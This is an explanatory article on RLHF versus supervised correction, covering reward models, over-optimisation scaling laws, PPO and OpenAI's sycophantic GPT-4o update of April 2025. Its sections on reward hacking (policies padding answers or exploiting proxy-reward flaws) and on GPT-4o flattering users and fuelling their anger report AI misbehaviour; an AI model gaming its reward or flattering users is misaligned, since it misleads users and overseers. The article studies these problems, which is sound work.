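# Reinforcement learning from human feedback compared with supervised correction of model outputs

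## Two ways to change what a language model says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and supervised correction are two families of methods for changing how a trained language model answers. In RLHF, people judge the model's answers, developers use those judgements to train a second model (the reward model) to score answers, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. In supervised correction, a person or another model writes a better version of a bad answer, which is then used to train either the language model itself or a separate model, a corrector, that rewrites its answers. Developers often use both kinds of training. Models that go through RLHF learn from example answers first, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

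Lambert traces the modern form of RLHF to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and soon used it for summarising text. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three-stage recipe that others copied: supervised training on example answers, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, using the same methods but collecting the data slightly differently.

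### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\cdot\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

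Here θ stands for the weights, the usually billions of adjustable numbers inside the model. Every possible answer has some probability, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Changing the model means moving probability from the bad answers to the good ones. Researchers call this distribution over answers the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In the same terms, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the text so far as a state, the next token as an action and the finished answer as a trajectory.

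Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Each training step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the simplest loss of all the methods in this field. Someone supplies a target answer y* for the prompt, and the loss is the negative log-probability of that target:

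$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the target's tokens, and the subscript "<t" stands for all the tokens before position t. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount added grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Developers use the same loss in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text from the web. Lambert notes that in SFT the loss skips the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions, and that the steps are ten to a hundred times smaller. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak step size went from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

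Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) a healthy adult can take, and the model replies, "A healthy adult can safely take up to 8 grams a day." The usual limit is 4 grams, and twice that can cause severe liver damage. Suppose also that the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.2 at that point in the sentence. If the target answer has "4" there, that token adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, to the loss. After training raises the probability of "4" to 0.9, the token adds only about 0.1.

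At this position, the gradient raises the model's raw score for "4" with a strength of 0.8, which is 1 minus the token's current probability. It lowers the raw score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the score for "8" is pushed down with a strength of 0.6. SFT therefore makes the wrong dose less likely, even though the target answer doesn't contain it. Where the model already gives the target word a high probability, as with "grams", the scores hardly change.

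### Three records of one mistake

People who see a bad reply can write a target answer for it, score it, or compare it with another reply.

A score might be a thumbs-down, or 1 on a scale of 1 to 5. It is quick to give and doesn't depend on a comparison with other answers, so two dangerous answers can both get a 1. It doesn't show which part of the answer was wrong or what should replace it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by an AI company, illustrates this with a model that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. A bad mark makes the whole solution less likely, but it doesn't show whether the model took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call this an information bottleneck. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, every token of an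 answer gets the same push from its score, so a low mark for the paracetamol reply counts against "healthy adult" as much as against "8". The error is singled out only over many sampled replies, as the ones with "8" score badly and the ones with "4" score well, while the words they share are made less likely by some scores and more likely by others.

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The main argument for using such pairs, given by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. However, a pair doesn't record how good either answer is in absolute terms. If one answer gives a dose of 8 grams and the other 6 grams, a careful annotator will prefer the 6, even if that dose could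 still put someone in hospital. Liu and colleagues note that under the standard statistical model of such choices, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how well the model fits the data.

Preference pairs also don't include the annotator's reasons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that its information was from a particular date, and advised the user to check. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The name is the most likely reason, but the answer was also longer and more cautious, and it is impossible to tell from a single pair which difference mattered. Annotators sometimes record how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on an eight-point scale. According to Lambert, developers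 have generally reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training the reward model.

A correction is an improved version of the model's answer. For example, a pharmacist changes "8" to "4" and leaves the other eleven words alone. Comparing the correction with the original shows where the mistake was and what should replace it. Correcting also takes little effort here, because a decent answer may need only a small edit. The argument that comparing answers is easier than writing them applies to answers written from scratch.

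A correction doesn't measure how much the mistake mattered. It may also be incomplete, since a user may fix only the worst sentence. And the SFT loss weights tokens by how improbable they were, not by how important they are. If the pharmacist fixes the dose and also changes "a day" to "in any 24-hour period", the unusual phrasing can affect the training update as strongly as the corrected number.

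A correction can also be turned into a preference or a score, although a score alone can't be turned back into a correction. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, a study of what a writing assistant can learn when users edit its drafts. The edited text can serve as a target for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The edited and original texts also form a preference pair, with the edit preferred. Reinforcement learning can minimize the edit distance, which is a count of the changes between the two texts. In their experiments with simulated users, combining methods that learned from these signals worked better than relying on any one of them.

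Edit distance is not always a reliable training signal, though. It is a sensible stand-in for quality when the complaint is about style, as with an email draft. But the dangerous paracetamol reply needs only a one-character correction, so it looks nearly perfect when measured by edit distance, which it would not if a person scored it.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the parts of an answer that they liked or disliked and explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked parts one by one from left to right, and each pair of successive drafts became a preference pair. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary comparisons or on pairs in which the whole answer had changed at once.

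Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found something similar with a model as the critic. A model trained with a step-by-step critique of its own reasoning scored 16.11 points higher than one trained using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, and 5.27 points higher than one trained with a reference solution. The 5.27-point gap is the better estimate of what feedback on specific steps adds, because both of those runs used self-distillation, while the GRPO run differed in its training algorithm as well as its feedback.

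### Two questions that sort the methods

Training data is on-policy if the answers come from the model as it is now, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, such as a person, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from whether training is offline or online, which depends on whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing. Lambert notes that people use "on-policy" more loosely for preference data, where it often means only that the answers came from a closely related model.

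Off-policy text, which the model did not generate, can show it things it would almost never write by itself. The drawback is that the model practises in contexts another writer produced. Thinking Machines compare this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose brilliant moves occur in positions a novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning is like playing one's own games without a coach and learning only the result.

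Imitation learning theory gives a rough estimate of how large the problem can get. If a learner disagrees with its teacher a fraction ε of the time in situations the teacher visits, its total error over L steps can grow as εL². If the learner practices in its own situations with the teacher's advice, this can fall to εL, so making an answer ten times as long raises the bound tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, since they produce distributions over tokens, while the theorem assumes single actions that are right or wrong.

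Whether the answers come from the current model is one useful question to put to a training method. Whether training uses a learned reward is another. Together they give a grid:

| | Learned reward | No learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers from the current model** | RLHF | Self-distillation |
| **Answers from another source** | SFT on stored answers that a reward model has picked | SFT on corrections; DPO; a separate corrector |

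- **RLHF** samples fresh answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and reinforces the high scorers, usually with the algorithm PPO and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.
- **SFT on corrections** counts as off-policy because its targets come from whoever made the correction, even if most of the words in a lightly edited answer are the model's own.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains the policy straight on a stored set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model.
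- **A separate corrector**, such as Aligner, learns by SFT to turn a prompt and a flawed answer into a better answer, while the model that wrote the flawed answer stays unchanged.
- **Self-distillation** samples an answer, shows the same model some feedback on it, and trains the model to give each token the probability that it would have had with the feedback in view.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) illustrates self-distillation with a user who wants a yes or no to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. With the complaint in its prompt, the model recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that the complaint made less likely and raises the probability of those it made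 more likely.

A method's place on the grid can change with the source of its training answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues also ran their method on about 14,000 logged conversations with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which makes that version off-policy. Online variants of DPO move from off-policy to on-policy by drawing new answers from the current model during training.

### What "supervised" refers to

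RLHF also uses supervised learning to train its reward model. Supervised learning uses a loss that compares a model's output with a label in a dataset, and here the labels are people's choices between answers. Liu and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, fitting the reward model is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

DPO blurs the line from the other side. Its loss is a supervised classification loss on preference pairs, but its inventors derived it from the objective of RLHF, which is high reward minus a penalty for distance from a frozen reference model. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form. Solved for the reward, it gives

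$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\bigr]$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one compares them. What remains is a prediction of people's choices that involves only the policy and the reference model, and training can fit that prediction directly. It is no surprise that the labels vary. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) files DPO under "off-policy RL", while Liu and colleagues call it one-stage preference optimisation.

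The reinforcement learning step resembles SFT in how it updates the model's weights for each token. SFT moves the weights along the gradient of the token's log-probability. In their basic form, policy-gradient methods such as PPO multiply this gradient by a number that is positive if the answer did better than expected and negative if it did worse. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) generalises this to treat SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation as one weighted supervised update. The methods then differ in where the contexts come from, what produces the tokens and how each token is weighted.

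*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT as copying behaviour that people like, and RLHF as trying to recover the goal behind that behaviour and then optimise it. RLHF therefore assumes that a single number can express what the user wants and that a trained model can estimate this number. SFT on the pharmacist's correction needs neither assumption. Everything in RLHF after the reward model is trained depends on both, because the reward model, rather than a person, scores the policy's new answers.

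## How a reward model turns human comparisons into a score

A reward model learns from a limited stock of human comparisons and then has to score answers that nobody has compared.

### From rankings to a number

The usual method has changed little since InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI took about 33,000 prompts, sampled four to nine answers to each, and had contractors rank them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so ranking produces comparisons much faster than showing people two answers at a time.

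The reward model starts as a copy of a language model. InstructGPT's started from one that had already gone through SFT. At each position in a text, a language model condenses everything so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer turns that list into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the hidden state. In the most common design, according to Lambert, the new layer uses only the hidden state at the last token, when the model has processed the whole answer. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers by Liu and colleagues' count, so its reward layer needs 4,096 weights. Training adjusts these along with all the other weights in the model.

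The number gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Under this model, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r_w is the score of the answer the annotator preferred and r_l is the score of the other one, then

$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

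The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

If the reward model scores both answers equally, it predicts a 50% chance that a person would agree with the annotator, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred answer 1.0 higher, the predicted chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. With a gap of 3.0, the chance is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If it scores the preferred answer 1.0 lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Each training step pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, with a strength of 1 minus the predicted chance. That strength is 0.73 for the pair in the wrong order and 0.05 for the pair with a gap of 3.0, so training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

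Annotators often disagree, and the loss accounts for this. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another just under three-quarters of the time. Suppose 73 people out of 100 prefer the first of two answers. Once the gap between the scores reaches 1.0, each of their labels pushes it wider with a strength of 0.27, while each of the other 27 labels pushes it back with a strength of 0.73. The total pushes are then equal, so the gap settles there. A pair with a single label has no opposing labels, so the reward model can keep widening a gap that reflects one person's whim. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the comparisons only once to avoid this kind of overfitting. InstructGPT's reward model at first overfitted even in a single pass, because one answer could appear in up to eight pairs. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

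The scores also have to fit many pairs at once. If three answers to the paracetamol question give doses of 4, 6 and 8 grams, and each scores 1.0 higher than the next, the gap between the 4-gram and 8-gram answers is 2.0. The model therefore predicts that 88% of people would prefer the 4-gram answer, even if nobody compared those two. Giving each answer a single score also means that the model cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, and that it averages people with opposite tastes. Because only the gaps matter, OpenAI could shift InstructGPT's scores so that the answers its labellers had written averaged 0.

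### What the score makes possible

The advantage of a reward model is that it can score any number of answers that no person has read. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that collecting human ratings during training would cost too much because the policy samples so many answers.

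Judging an answer is also often easier than writing one, so a reward model can in principle give its highest score to an answer better than any its annotators could have written. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on corrections instead trains the model on answers that are only as good as their writers could make them.

*SuperHF* (2023) cites earlier work on summarisation in which a reward model made better use of preference pairs than SFT on the preferred answers did, because it carried people's preferences over to a wider range of answers. Developers can also reuse the reward model afterwards, as Wu (2025) notes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*. For example, the reward model can pick the best of several answers to a user's question, with no further training of the policy.

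### Why old comparisons mislead about new answers

The method depends on the score staying accurate for answers unlike the ones people compared, and there is reason to doubt that it will. Most of the answers that OpenAI's labellers ranked came from models that had only gone through SFT. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards high-scoring answers, which may be rare or absent in the comparisons. The further the policy shifts, the more the reward model has to extrapolate.

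*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the ones that people compared, the reward model may learn that a longer answer is always better. The policy then keeps adding words well past the point where they help. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where models wrote very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

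Random error in the scores does less damage than systematic error. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, some of the highest-scoring answers are just lucky. When quality and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, half of any gain in the score is real and half is luck, so true quality still rises, but by less than the score. True quality falls only if the reward model's errors are largest on exactly the answers that training favours.

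In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model can give three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. That feature is fully present in the third answer and absent from the other two, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Before the model is trained on these scores, the reward model looks useful because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third rarely appears.

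Optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means harder optimisation.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate optimisation (λ = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Hard optimisation (λ = 0.02) | 14% | under 0.1% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

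At first, optimisation mainly moves probability from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Then the third answer gains most of the probability. The score rises throughout, while true quality rises and then falls below where it started. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The effect was familiar by 2022, but nobody had measured it carefully, because that would have taken an enormous number of human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of those pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not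 use to train the policy.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far each had moved the policy, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution over answers and the original one. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

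The α term describes the early improvement in the gold score, and the β term describes what reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

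Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further from the starting model before quality fell. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons made a large difference, but training on the same comparisons four times made none. The KL penalty, which is usually added to keep the policy close to the starting model, had about the same effect as stopping training early.

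These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now old. The gold model is also the same kind of network as the proxies, not a person, so it may share mistakes with them that a person would catch. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

Doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. But quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The ranking is still perfect, so choosing the top-scoring answer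 does no harm. Other patterns of error can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models to measure how much additional comparisons improve the result. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. Their proxies were models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the score about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but requires fifty times as many additional labels.

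If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of m random answers beats the average by roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, so it can't identify anything better than the best of those. The same theory implies that the safe distance for optimisation, measured by KL divergence, should grow only with the logarithm of M. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored answers, and didn't train a policy.

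*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on medical questions. The reward came from a cheap general-purpose model that graded each answer against a written list of criteria, not from a Bradley-Terry model. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, about twenty times as expensive, graded Qwen3's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

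The stronger judge may have its own biases, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down and couldn't make it fall while the other curve rose. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raised the score. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the late scores by up to 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science questions, and left the peak scores about the same.

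### Fresh feedback, and feedback in words

When comparisons become outdated, developers can pause training, collect judgements on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and resume. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k such rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), later work by Wolf and colleagues also found that retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

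Developers can also search for a reward model's mistakes before the policy encounters them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used the reward model to steer a language model towards answers that the reward model would score wrongly, such as harmless answers with low scores. They did this for the most influential 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model with the new examples. The retrained model was more robust to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, and no less accurate on ordinary pairs.

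Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used richer feedback than new comparisons. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Strong models stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer, then scored it out of 100. A copy of the weaker model served as the proxy, grading the policy's answers during training.

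To see how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured how much of that gain each kind of proxy could recover and how many fewer expert judgements it needed.

| What the proxy learned from the expert | Qwen3-8B (stories) | Haiku 4.5 (research plans) |
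|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric or examples in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the written feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Even the 8% and 39% are generous, because they come from the last checkpoint before the expert's score began to drop. A better prompt helped the proxy with the stories but worked no better than the plain instructions for the plans. Only fine-tuning worked in both settings. Every few hundred steps, Ye and Benton sampled answers from the latest policy, collected the expert's critiques of them, and trained the proxy to produce the same critiques and scores.

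The expert's comments mattered more than the scores. In the story setting, a proxy that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that learned from both. Ye and Benton also gave Qwen3-8B a single-number output, like that of an ordinary reward model, and trained it only on the expert's scores. Although it had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps after every update. When the proxy learned from the comments, the policy could train for 800 steps between updates without over-optimising.

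This is good evidence that a bare score loses useful information, but it isn't a clean test of the Bradley-Terry method. The single-number proxy learned from scores out of 100 rather than comparisons, and only in the story setting. The other proxies also reasoned in writing before giving a score, which may explain part of their advantage.

In another experiment, Ye and Benton kept the proxy reward models from successive rounds and used each to train the policy again from the beginning. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained model's answers, didn't. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the start, and the difference appeared only after several hundred steps of training. So a test on ordinary answers may not show which reward model will remain reliable during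 training.

Ye and Benton covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and a human expert would probably be less consistent than Claude Opus. Still, their results make the contrast between RLHF and supervised correction less sharp. A written critique resembles a correction in that it explains what is wrong, and in their experiments SFT on critiques made the reinforcement learning work better.

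### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These experiments treat the gold model or the expert as correct by definition, and the proxy falls short of it. Human labels can also be a poor guide to what people need. Gao and colleagues described this as a separate source of over-optimisation that their set-up couldn't capture. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT seems to be an example.

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

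OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, so their feedback probably made the problem worse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

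OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before launch, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward signal, so it was likely to miss the same fault. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

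OpenAI's account can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed by themselves, because it is an early assessment of the company's own mistake and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. But if users reward agreement, collecting more of their ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would reward agreement too. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and hold back a model over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

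## Reinforcement learning against the reward

Once they have a reward model, developers have to decide how far a high score may pull the language model from where it started.

### The objective and its best solution

The obvious goal is the highest possible average reward. As Korbak and Perez show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), a model that fully met this goal would always give the one answer with the top score. If the reward model happened to overrate that answer, nothing would hold the model back. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as SFT left it:

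$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here E is the average over answers sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to answers that were improbable under the reference model. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

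The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. Since r equals β log e^(r/β), the reward and the penalty combine into a single average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The bottom of the fraction isn't a probability distribution, because its values over all answers don't add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), turns it into one:

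$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy doesn't affect the first term of J. The second term is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is 0 only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayesian inference. In this reading, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains in detail, the reference model is the prior belief about what to write, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief.

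Suppose the model answers the paracetamol question in only two ways. The corrected answer, with 4 grams, has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1. The flawed answer, with 8 grams, has a probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0.

| β | Weight of the corrected answer | Weight of the flawed answer | Best probability for the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 × e¹ = 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 × e² = 1.48 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
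| 0.1 | 0.2 × e¹⁰ ≈ 4,405 | 0.8 | above 0.999 |

Training stops raising the corrected answer's probability at 0.40 because, beyond that point, the penalty grows faster than the reward. At β = 1, always giving the corrected answer would yield a reward of 1 and a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, for a total of −0.61, which is worse than the 0.2 the model started with. At 0.40, the penalty is only 0.11 and the total is 0.30. With SFT on the correction, the loss keeps falling until the corrected answer has a probability of 1, unless the developer stops training first.

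The formula also makes the result of RLHF depend on how likely the model already was to give each answer. For an answer with a reference probability of one in a million to become as likely as all the others together, its reward must exceed theirs by about 14β. Training would also have to sample that answer before reinforcing it, either from the start or after reinforcing more likely answers that score well and lead towards it. A pharmacist's correction puts the right answer into the training data, however improbable it was.

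### One step of PPO

No one can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead approach the optimum through many small updates, and the classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, PPO uses four models.

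| Model | Job | Does it learn at this stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | No |
| Reference model | Supplies the probability that each token had before training | No |
| Critic | Predicts, partway through an answer, what it will eventually earn | Yes |

Each training step begins by sampling answers from the policy. InstructGPT's policy generated one answer to each of 512 prompts per step. The software records the probability that the policy gave each token when it was sampled.

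The reward model then scores each finished answer, and this score is the reward for the answer's last token. Every token also has a penalty for drift from the reference model, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 has a penalty of about 0.02. The KL penalty is the sum of these token penalties over each answer, averaged over many answers.

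The critic then helps to work out which tokens deserve the credit. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the reward it receives, plus the critic's prediction after the token, minus its prediction before:

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In the two-answer example, leaving out the drift charge, a perfect critic predicts 0.2 just before the dose, because one answer in five is right. If the policy writes "4", the prediction rises to 1 and the token gets an advantage of 0.8. If it writes "8", the prediction drops to 0 and the advantage is −0.2. The words after the dose don't change the prediction, so their advantage is 0. A good critic can thus locate a mistake much as a correction does, but the policy has to come up with the right dose by itself. Real critics are far from perfect, so implementations usually blend this one-step estimate with others that cover more steps and depend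 less on the critic.

The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Sampling is slow, so developers like to make several updates from one batch of answers. But the answers came from the policy as it was before the first of those updates, and they become a worse guide with each one. PPO deals with this by clipping. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises

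$$\min\bigl(\rho A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)$$

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the usual ε of 0.2, raising "4" from 0.2 to 0.24 improves this quantity, and raising it further adds nothing. If an update has mistakenly pushed "4" down to 0.15, the minimum picks the unclipped term, so the gradient can still repair the damage. Clipping only takes away the incentive to go further, and updates for other answers can still carry the token past 0.24.

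InstructGPT's training split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts and made one update from each. For the first part, ρ was exactly 1, so clipping could matter only for the other seven. The critic was trained at the same time to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards the answers received. After the eight updates, the policy sampled a new batch.

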